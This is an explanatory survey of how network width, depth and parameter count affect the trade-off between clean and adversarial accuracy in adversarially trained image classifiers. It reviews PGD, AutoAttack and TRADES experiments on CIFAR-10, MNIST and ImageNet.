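# Model capacity and overparameterization in the trade-off between adversarial robustness and accuracy

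## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the size of a network

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can usually make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The best-established remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on such pictures. This makes the network much harder to fool but usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. One long-standing explanation for this loss of accuracy is that the networks are too small, because labelling pictures correctly while resisting attacks takes a more complex function than labelling alone. Testing that explanation requires careful definitions of "robust", "accuracy" and "bigger".

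### The box around an image

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, which is meaningful only once the attacker's allowed changes are specified. Under the usual rule, given by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is any valid image within distance ε of x whose top-scoring class is wrong. The set of all images within that distance is called the ε-ball, and ε is the perturbation budget.

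Most experiments measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The "ball" is then a box, because each pixel value can move up or down by up to ε independently of the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the box has 3,072 dimensions and 2^3072 corners, far too many to check one by one.

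Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a measure of how wrong the network's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in its box:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

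Here D is the distribution of the data, y is the true label and δ is the change to the image. Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization, which is the trainer's. It searches for a damaging δ for each image in a batch, then adjusts θ using the altered images as training data. The search has to start again at every step because each adjustment changes the network.

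Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to approximate the inner maximum. The attack begins at a random point in the box. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, whose sign gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. It moves every pixel value a fixed step α in that direction, and pulls back to the edge any value that has left the box (this is the projection). Then it repeats:

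$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 within a budget of ε = 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so researchers attack the network and report the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. This figure can be too high but never too low, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

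PGD can still fail with more steps. Croce and Hein traced such failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the loss it normally maximizes. If a network multiplies all its output scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but its confidence approaches 100% and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. Against one published defence, a cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.67%, while other attacks could reduce it to about 40%.

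Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's output scores, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They ran the ensemble on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for a model from Mądry and colleagues, and from 66.9% to 26.93% for another defence.

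AutoAttack is still the basis of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, but its figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far a result is from the true worst case and that it tests only one ε. When they varied ε for ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the change to an image, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A one-point lead at a single ε is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

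### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective never looks at the clean image as such. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity: the error under attack equals the ordinary error plus the "boundary error", the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part. In the notation of Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, it reads:

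$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any change of output inside the box, and the true label y does not appear in it, so a network that gave every image the same answer would bring it to zero.

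The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ) controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights. It reached 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at 5. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Changing the weight can therefore move a network of fixed size almost anywhere along the trade-off curve, so comparing two sizes trained with different weights confounds the effect of size with that of the weight.

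### Two different gaps

In papers on this subject, "the gap" can mean either of two quantities. The clean-accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a normally trained network minus that of an adversarially trained network of the same architecture and size. The clean-to-robust gap is a single model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, which equals the boundary error defined by Zhang and colleagues.

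Their largest CIFAR-10 network classified 95.29% of clean images correctly after normal training and 84.92% after training with TRADES, a drop of 10.4 points. Unlike this drop, the gap between the TRADES-trained network's clean and robust accuracy depends on the attack. It was 28.5 points under the PGD attack they used and 31.8 points under AutoAttack.

The two can move in opposite directions as a network grows. Take some invented numbers:

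| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, normal training | 90% | 95% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 78% | 88% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 45% | 50% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 12 points | 7 points |
| Clean-to-robust gap | 33 points | 38 points |

The large network is better in every row that measures accuracy. It loses less clean accuracy, but the gap between its clean and robust accuracy is wider because its clean accuracy rose more than its robust accuracy. One paper could therefore correctly report that size closes "the gap" and another that size widens it, if the first meant the loss of clean accuracy and the second meant the difference between clean and robust accuracy. The claim that networks lose clean accuracy because they are too small is about the first of these measures.

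In the real TRADES sweep, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy from 64.8 to 31.1 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points.

### What counts as a larger network

Capacity is the richness of the set of functions a network can represent. Researchers don't measure it directly. They usually use the number of parameters (adjustable weights), the depth (number of successive layers), the width (number of channels, or feature maps, per layer) and the compute (number of arithmetic operations) as proxies.

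Much of the evidence comes from WideResNets, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced by widening the residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and ten times the channels of the original thin design. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because widening a layer multiplies both its input and output channels. WRN-40-1 has 0.6 million parameters, WRN-40-2 has 2.2 million, WRN-40-4 has 8.9 million and WRN-40-8 has 35.7 million. Networks with similar parameter counts can have very different shapes. A thin residual network with 1,001 layers has 10.2 million parameters, not far from the 8.9 million of the 40-layer WRN-40-4. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on enlarging networks during adversarial training, warns that capacity is not one-dimensional and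 that adding parameters does not always improve robustness.

Compute is an even looser proxy for capacity. One pass through WRN-28-10 takes 10.5 billion operations and one through the 266-million-parameter WRN-70-16 takes 77.6 billion, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. But every PGD step during training adds a forward and a backward pass, so using more steps can multiply training compute several times without adding any parameters.

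Normally trained networks also improve with size, up to a point. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's experiments, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 6.85% for WRN-40-1 to 4.66% for WRN-40-8, but it was 4.17% for WRN-28-10 and 4.33% for the larger WRN-28-12. If larger adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy, we therefore learn little about how much clean accuracy adversarial training sacrifices unless the same networks are also trained normally.

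A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples, and it interpolates when it fits their labels exactly. WRN-28-10 has about 730 parameters for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is more than enough to fit the images as points. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies the harder task of giving the right label throughout a ball around every training point. For small balls, this requires as many parameters as ordinary interpolation, but the number grows as the balls get larger. A network can therefore be overparameterized for clean training but not for adversarial training.

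The Lipschitz constant also connects a network's size to its robustness. It is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it, so a small constant means a smooth function. Suppose a two-class network labels an image "cat" when its score is positive. If an image has a score of 1 and the constant near that image is 20, no change to the image smaller than 0.05 can bring the score down to zero. The law of robustness, a theorem about how many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data requires, is stated in terms of this constant.

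### Points, boxes and the rival explanations

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the intuition behind the capacity explanation with a drawing. A straight line separates two classes of points, but it cuts through some of the squares drawn around them, and each cut square contains adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend around them. This more complicated boundary needs a more flexible function, and hence a larger network. They then tested this explanation experimentally.

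The drawing assumes that the squares do not overlap, which seems to be true for standard datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes lies 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Boxes around two images would touch only if the images were within about 0.062 of each other, twice the budget, so there is room for a boundary between the classes. The paper also proved that when classes are this well separated, some smooth function classifies every box correctly. The proof does not give the size of network that could represent this function, or show that training would find it.

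Some of the complexity in a robust network's decision boundary may not be useful. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that complicated boundaries are still a widely accepted explanation for the accuracy loss. When the researchers weakened the training attack on images close to the boundary, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy could improve, which suggests that part of the complexity comes from how the network is trained.

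Four explanations of the clean-accuracy cost are in play:

- Too little capacity: the set of functions a network can represent is too simple to contain one that is both accurate and robust, a view that Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, trace to Nakkiran.
- Too little data: *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a simple statistical model in which one example is enough for good clean accuracy, while robust accuracy takes many more.
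- Unsuitable training: Yang and colleagues blame methods that fail to make the network smooth near the data, or that do so on training images without generalizing to new ones.
- A conflict built into the task: Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a problem where high accuracy depends on many faint cues that an attacker can reverse, so that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

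The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers classifiers of every size, so adding capacity would not remove the trade-off in their problem. Morris and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for two-class problems with smoothly varying data. If the classifier can take any shape, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε from that of the most accurate one, or of order ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The two results are consistent because the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed contains a cue that takes only the values +1 and −1, which the smoothness conditions exclude. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs more closely resemble that problem or the smoothly varying data.

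How much an experiment on network size can show depends partly on whether the experimenters increased width, depth, parameters or compute, and on what they held fixed, especially the training data, the budget ε and the TRADES weight. It also depends on how strong an attack they used to measure robust accuracy. Unless they also report results for a normally trained network of the same size, readers can't calculate how much robust training reduces clean accuracy.

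## The first capacity experiments, 2016 to 2017

The early evidence that robust networks have to be large comes from two sets of experiments, one on ImageNet in 2016 and one on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2017. They used different kinds of adversarial training and measured success differently, and one set supports the capacity explanation better than the other.

### Inception at half and double width

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their training method was milder than the min-max objective. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave these a weight of 0.3, so they made up only about 23% of the total weight in the loss. For each attacked image, they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.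 Their attack, called "step l.l.", takes a single gradient step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%. When Kurakin and colleagues deepened the network by adding two Inception blocks, the drop shrank to 0.6 points (78.7% to 78.1%). The deeper network was also more accurate under the one-step attack at ε = 8, scoring 75.6% compared with 74.5% for the original network. They concluded that deeper models benefit more from adversarial training and lose less clean accuracy.

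The second half of that conclusion is based on a difference of 0.2 points, which is about the size of the sampling error for an accuracy measured on 50,000 validation images. In another of their tables, computed after 140,000 training steps, the original network loses 0.9 points. They offer a reason why size might matter. Adversarial training may act as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when a network overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training images, and constraining them further could only add to those errors.

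Adding depth also changed much else about the architecture, so Kurakin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on width. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ, ranging from 0.5 to 2. Because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of width, the largest network had about 16 times as many as the smallest. At each ρ they trained one network with adversarial training and one without, and measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean images.

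Clean accuracy rose with ρ in every experiment, but with diminishing gains. For adversarially trained networks under one-step attacks, the ratio also rose consistently and approached 1 at double width. Under iterative attacks, which take many small steps, the upward trend had exceptions and the ratio never came near 1. For normally trained networks, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width.

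The ratio is a poor measure of accuracy loss because, like the clean-to-robust gap, it doesn't show what normal training would have achieved. The paired networks would have shown the loss in clean accuracy at every width, but Kurakin and colleagues plotted only the ratio. The ratio can also rise without a real gain in robustness. When they trained and tested a network on FGSM examples at ε = 8, it classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this "label leaking" and switched to the least-likely-class attack to avoid it.

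The ImageNet results have a more serious problem, which Kurakin and colleagues reported themselves. The adversarially trained network had very little robustness to iterative attacks. When they applied the least-likely-class attack in many small steps at ε = 8, it kept 3.0% accuracy, against 1.8% for the normally trained network. Under a second iterative attack it did slightly worse than the normally trained network (23.5% against 26.4%). The 0.8-point loss in accuracy is therefore not a good measure of how much accuracy a robust network would lose. They also tried training on iterative examples, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

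### The collapse of small networks on MNIST

A year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work without an enormous network. Their capacity experiments began on MNIST with a tiny convolutional network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 hidden units. They doubled all three numbers repeatedly, up to 16 times the original. The attacker could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

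With normal training, even the small networks became accurate classifiers. With PGD training, the same networks gave every image the same label, so their clean accuracy was about 10% on ten roughly equal classes. The largest architecture, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, is the one Mądry and colleagues used for their main MNIST model. It reached 99.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 98.8% with PGD training, and the PGD-trained version still classified 89.3% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD restarted 20 times. As networks in this one family grew, the clean accuracy lost to PGD training fell from nearly all of it to 0.4 points. Theorists later compared this curve with the law of robustness.

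Adversarial training can settle on a useless classifier when a useful one is within reach, because the useless one can have a lower worst-case loss. A network that ignores its input and assigns each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, and no attacker can raise it. In an invented example, a small network labels clean digits well, but an attacker can fool it on 70% of them, pushing the probability of the true class down to 1%. The loss on each fooled image is then 4.6, so the average loss is at least 3.2, and training favors the useless network. A larger network avoids this if it can represent a function with a worst-case loss below 2.30. Mądry and colleagues explain the collapse this way, arguing that small capacity forces training to sacrifice clean performance for any robustness at all.

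That account assumes that the small network has no better solution, but there may be one that training fails to find. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied how the budget ε affects optimization in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They proved that for linear classifiers, once ε is large enough, setting all the weights to zero minimizes the worst-case loss, which gives a constant classifier. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but their experiments showed something similar. With a large ε, the gradients were small at the start of training, and the network got stuck near its random starting point.

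They also describe how a narrow network can become permanently stuck. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is "dead", and adversarial training tends to favour dead units because no perturbation affects them. If every unit in one layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning, and the layers after it receive the same input for every image, so the network's output is constant. This usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large, since a layer with few units is more likely to lose all of them. Mądry's smallest network, with 2 filters in its first layer and an ε of 0.3, fits that description well.

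If optimization is part of the problem, a better training schedule should help without extra parameters, and two groups found that it does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training at large ε can't reduce the loss enough even on the training images, but becomes feasible when it starts from the weights of a network trained at a smaller ε. Liu and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero during training. For a VGG network (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, a linear increase improved clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, while robust accuracy under PGD stayed at about 44%. For a ResNet-18, the same change barely affected clean accuracy and added about 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

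The VGG result also shows a loss of nearly five points of clean accuracy that had nothing to do with network size. Liu and colleagues argue that small networks often have robust solutions that training at a constant ε misses, and they point out that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one. Mądry and colleagues used a constant ε, so their experiment shows that small networks collapse under that procedure, but not how much of the failure comes from limits on what the networks can represent.

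### A ResNet and its ten-times-wider copy

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes, a residual network and a copy with layers ten times wider and roughly a hundred times the parameters. They held the data, the augmentation (random crops and flips) and the budget of ε = 8 fixed. They trained each size separately on clean images, FGSM examples and seven-step PGD examples. The first four numerical columns below give accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the last gives the final cross-entropy loss on the type of examples used in training.

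| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Wide, normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Original, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| Original, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
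| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The two gaps follow by subtraction, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

| | Original | Wide | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, normal training | 92.7% | 95.2% | +2.5 |
| Clean accuracy, PGD training | 79.4% | 87.3% | +7.9 |
| Robust accuracy, PGD training | 43.7% | 45.8% | +2.1 |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 13.3 points | 7.9 points | −5.4 |
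| Clean-to-robust gap | 35.7 points | 41.5 points | +5.8 |

Widening the network reduced the loss of clean accuracy from PGD training by about two fifths. This is the best early evidence for the capacity explanation, and it is quite good, because widening raised clean accuracy three times as much under PGD training as under normal training. But under PGD training, clean accuracy rose nearly four points for each point of robust accuracy, so the gap between them grew. By the ratio that Kurakin and colleagues used, the wide network even counts as less robust (0.52 against 0.55), although it is more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

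Under PGD training, widening the network cut the training loss from 1.11 to 0.0218, a factor of about 50. A loss of 1.11 corresponds to giving the true label a probability of about 33% on a typical attacked training image, and a loss of 0.0218 to about 98%. The wide network therefore fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, which the original could not do, but it classified only half of the test images correctly under the same seven-step attack.

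The simple capacity explanation, that a network can't bend its boundary around all the boxes, therefore accounts for the original network's trouble far better than the wide network's. The wide network found a boundary that goes around nearly all the boxes in the training set, at least when tested with seven-step PGD. Its remaining loss of 7.9 points in clean accuracy appears on new images, which suggests a shortage of data, or a training method that generalizes badly, more than a shortage of parameters. More size might still help, because larger networks can generalize better even after they fit their training data, but the benefit would have to come from a different mechanism than the one in Mądry's drawing of squares and lines.

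The FGSM rows are another reason to be careful about blaming capacity. Both networks scored higher on FGSM examples than on clean images and had no accuracy left under PGD, the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues took label leaking as a sign of insufficient capacity, a remark they later dropped. Their own figures count against it, because widening the network made it better at exploiting the weak attack. FGSM accuracy exceeded clean accuracy by 3.5 points in the original network and by 4.8 points in the wide one.

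### Does capacity alone help?

Under the heading "Capacity alone helps", Mądry and colleagues also reported that among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones resist one-step attacks better, especially at small ε. On CIFAR-10, the wide network was more accurate than the smaller one by 5.2 percentage points under FGSM and by 2.7 points under 20-step PGD.

Figures in their appendix undermine the CIFAR-10 part of this. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another, without using the second network's gradients. On the wide, normally trained network, transfer attacks lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients and should be stronger. Seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy left the network with 0.0% accuracy, against 4.1% for the white-box version, and FGSM examples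 from the copy left it with 21.3%, against 32.7%. The white-box attacks had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed. No transfer attack in the appendix beat the white-box attack on the original network. If each network's score is its lowest accuracy under either kind of attack, the wide network is less robust than the original, at 21.3% against 27.5% for FGSM and 0.0% against 1.2% for seven-step PGD.

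Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, examined the claim. They built a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and multiplied its width by up to 16. They trained these networks on clean images with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and attacked them with PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The widest network beat the narrowest by 10.14 points, but the difference fell to 0.41 points after they corrected the attack.

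The main fault was the vanishing cross-entropy gradient that also makes PGD fail on other overconfident networks. Lee and Chandrakasan fixed this by targeting the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. They also replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smooth approximations when computing gradients, and started some runs in a direction where the loss curves sharply. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary attack as many random starts and gradient computations as the corrected one.

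The fault was worse in wider networks. In networks trained without weight decay, aiming at the second most likely class lowered accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack by 3.8 points at width 4 and by 19.6 points at width 16. Wider networks were more confident, which made their adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

They found the same pattern when they removed weights instead. Starting from a normally trained WideResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, they pruned all but 7.5% of the convolutional weights in nine rounds. Without weight decay, accuracy fell by more than 25 points under the ordinary attack, as if the network had needed the removed weights to be robust, but by less than one point under the corrected attack.

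The corrected results are limited because an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is large for a network with no adversarial training. One width-4 network kept only 0.03% accuracy, and when every network is close to zero, width can make little measurable difference. The pattern was also different on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the ordinary attack showed much smaller differences between widths and correcting it sometimes increased them. Still, after correction, the CIFAR-10 results don't support the claim that capacity alone makes a network robust.

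### The adversarially trained pair under stronger attacks

The shrinkage from 10.14 to 0.41 points cannot be assumed to hold for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. When Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the evaluation of one adversarially trained network, a 28-layer WideResNet, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%. They tested a single width, so the result helps show how reliable PGD is on such networks but does not measure the benefit of width. The transfer attacks by Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this result, since every transferred PGD attack on their PGD-trained networks was at least ten points weaker than the white-box attack, as expected.

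None of this affects the finding that the loss in clean accuracy shrank from 13.3 to 7.9 points, because clean accuracy is measured without an attack. A better attack could only change the measured robustness that the wide network gained in exchange for the 7.9 points it still lost. With only two network sizes, though, the experiment can't show whether the loss would keep shrinking in a wider network or level off.

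The gain in robust accuracy is less certain. The wide network's lead over the original shrank as the attacks got stronger, from 4.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under seven-step PGD and 2.1 under twenty-step PGD. For a model from the same group, AutoAttack later measured a robust accuracy three points lower than another evaluation had, a drop larger than the lead under twenty-step PGD. The lead would survive if AutoAttack lowered both networks' accuracy by similar amounts, but the published figures for this pair stop at twenty steps. Neither network is close to later methods. RobustBench has entries with about 63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, some of them from networks that also trained on millions of synthetic images.

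## Widening a network while the training objective stays fixed

Mądry and colleagues trained both of their CIFAR-10 networks on the same objective, and many later comparisons of network size have done likewise. This looks like good experimental practice because it leaves size as the only difference. But adversarial training has a weight, often left implicit, that trades clean accuracy against robustness, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Network Width Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the weight that suits a narrow network is too small for a wide one. They write the objective as

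$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\hat{x}_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(L(\theta,\hat{x}_i,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the largest increase in that loss an attacker can cause. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel and leave only the worst-case loss, which is the objective Mądry and colleagues used. Replacing the difference in losses with a KL divergence gives TRADES, with λ in place of the weight β.

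*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2021) trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES in its main experiments, at widths 1, 5 and 10. The largest network had roughly a hundred times the parameters of the smallest. Training lasted 100 epochs, with the learning rate halved every epoch after the 75th to limit overfitting. The test attack was 20-step PGD with a step size of 0.007 and ε = 8/255. Earlier papers had used a step size of 0.003, which Wu and colleagues found less effective. The final version of the paper reports averages over three runs.

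### Correct and stable

Wu and colleagues split robustness into two conditions that an image must meet: the network labels the clean image correctly, and no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label. Clean accuracy is the share of images that meet the first condition. The paper introduces the term "perturbation stability" for the share that meet the second, which includes images that the network mislabels in the same way under every allowed perturbation.

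They argue from this identity that clean accuracy trades off against stability, and that the usual description of the trade-off, clean accuracy against robust accuracy, is misleading. An image has to be classified correctly to count as robust, so higher clean accuracy means more images can be robust. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, but it has to lose some of that stability to learn anything. In their training runs, stability fell as clean accuracy rose. The late decline in robust accuracy that is common in adversarial training also came mainly from falling stability, with little change in clean accuracy.

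The trade-off is only a tendency, unlike the identity, which is true by definition. Wu and colleagues measured nine published models and found that RST, a method that adds 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set, improved both clean accuracy and stability.

### One λ for three widths

The first three rows of the table show the networks that Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES at its usual weight of 6, and the last three show each width at the weight that gave it the highest robust accuracy. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, with "stable but wrong" equal to stability minus robust accuracy.

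| Width | λ | Clean | Robust | Stability | Clean-to-robust gap | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 69.33% | 28.45 | 21.52 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 54.45% | 68.27% | 29.99 | 13.82 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 67.25% | 30.72 | 13.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 48.01% | 71.92% | 25.77 | 23.91 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 55.61% | 72.00% | 25.98 | 16.39 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 56.43% | 72.04% | 25.78 | 15.61 |

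At λ = 6, going from width 1 to width 5 greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy. Going from 5 to 10 added half a point of clean accuracy and took away a quarter of a point of robust accuracy. The suggestion that extra width can make a network less robust is based on this small loss, which is weak evidence because it is smaller than the spread between repeated runs at width 10 (±0.39) and appears only under PGD. Under three other attacks at λ = 6, the width-10 network was more robust than the width-5 network, by 0.9 points under C&W (whose loss compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the wrong ones), 0.6 under FAB and 0.9 under Square Attack. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Lee and Chandrakasan had found that PGD overestimated the robustness of wide networks after normal training, but here it seems to slightly underestimate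 the robustness of one. In the first version of Wu and colleagues' paper, which used batches of 64 images rather than the final version's 128, the width-10 network was ahead even under PGD at every λ, by 1.3 points at λ = 6.

The fall in stability is better established, since it appears in both versions of the paper at every λ tried with TRADES. But stability also includes wrong answers. Between width 1 and width 10, the share of images that were stable and correct rose by 6.37 points, while the share that were stable and wrong fell by 8.45. Stability therefore fell by 2.08 points even though the network became more robust.

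Dividing the columns shows that the width-1 network was stable on 63% of the images it classified correctly and 91% of those it got wrong, so a network that makes fewer mistakes will tend to have lower stability overall. If the width-10 network had kept both rates and only made fewer mistakes, its stability would have been 66.9%, slightly below the 67.25% that Wu and colleagues measured. PGD may exaggerate this effect. It raises the loss on the true label, which mostly reinforces the mistake when the network already gets the image wrong, so the measured stability of wrong answers is probably too high.

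The number of mistakes hardly changed between widths 5 and 10, so this explanation accounts for only about a tenth of a point of the one-point fall in stability. Correctly classified images became slightly less stable, going from 64.5% to 63.8%, and so did misclassified ones.

In an ImageNet comparison in the paper's appendix, Wu and colleagues doubled the width of a 50-layer WideResNet and trained both sizes with a fast form of adversarial training at λ = 1. Stability fell from 72.29% to 70.10%, which they present as confirming their finding. But in the same table, robust accuracy rose from 38.34% to 51.65%, and top-5 clean accuracy (the true label is among the network's five best guesses) rose from 53.24% to 66.67%, so the wider network does not seem more vulnerable.

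### A λ for each width

When the weight is chosen separately for each width, the decline between widths 5 and 10 disappears, and robust accuracy is 48.01% at width 1, 55.61% at width 5 and 56.43% at width 10. Clean and robust accuracy both rise by 8.4 points between widths 1 and 10. The gap between them is about 26 points at all three widths, whereas it grew by 2.3 points at λ = 6. Stability is 72% at all three widths.

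A single λ affects networks of different widths differently because it fixes the rate at which training trades clean loss against the stability penalty. Training settles where a small further cut in the clean loss would raise the penalty by 1/λ times as much. A wide network can fit clean images more closely, so it reaches that point at a lower clean loss and a higher penalty. In the loss curves for λ = 6, the width-10 network had a lower clean loss and a higher penalty than the width-1 network.

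The larger weights lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount at every width, between 2.5 and 2.9 points. The gain in robust accuracy grew with width, from 0.2 points at width 1 to 1.2 at width 5 and 2.25 at width 10. Finding the exact optimum matters less, because robust accuracy changes little near its peak. At width 10, every λ from 12 to 21 gave between 55.96% and 56.43%.

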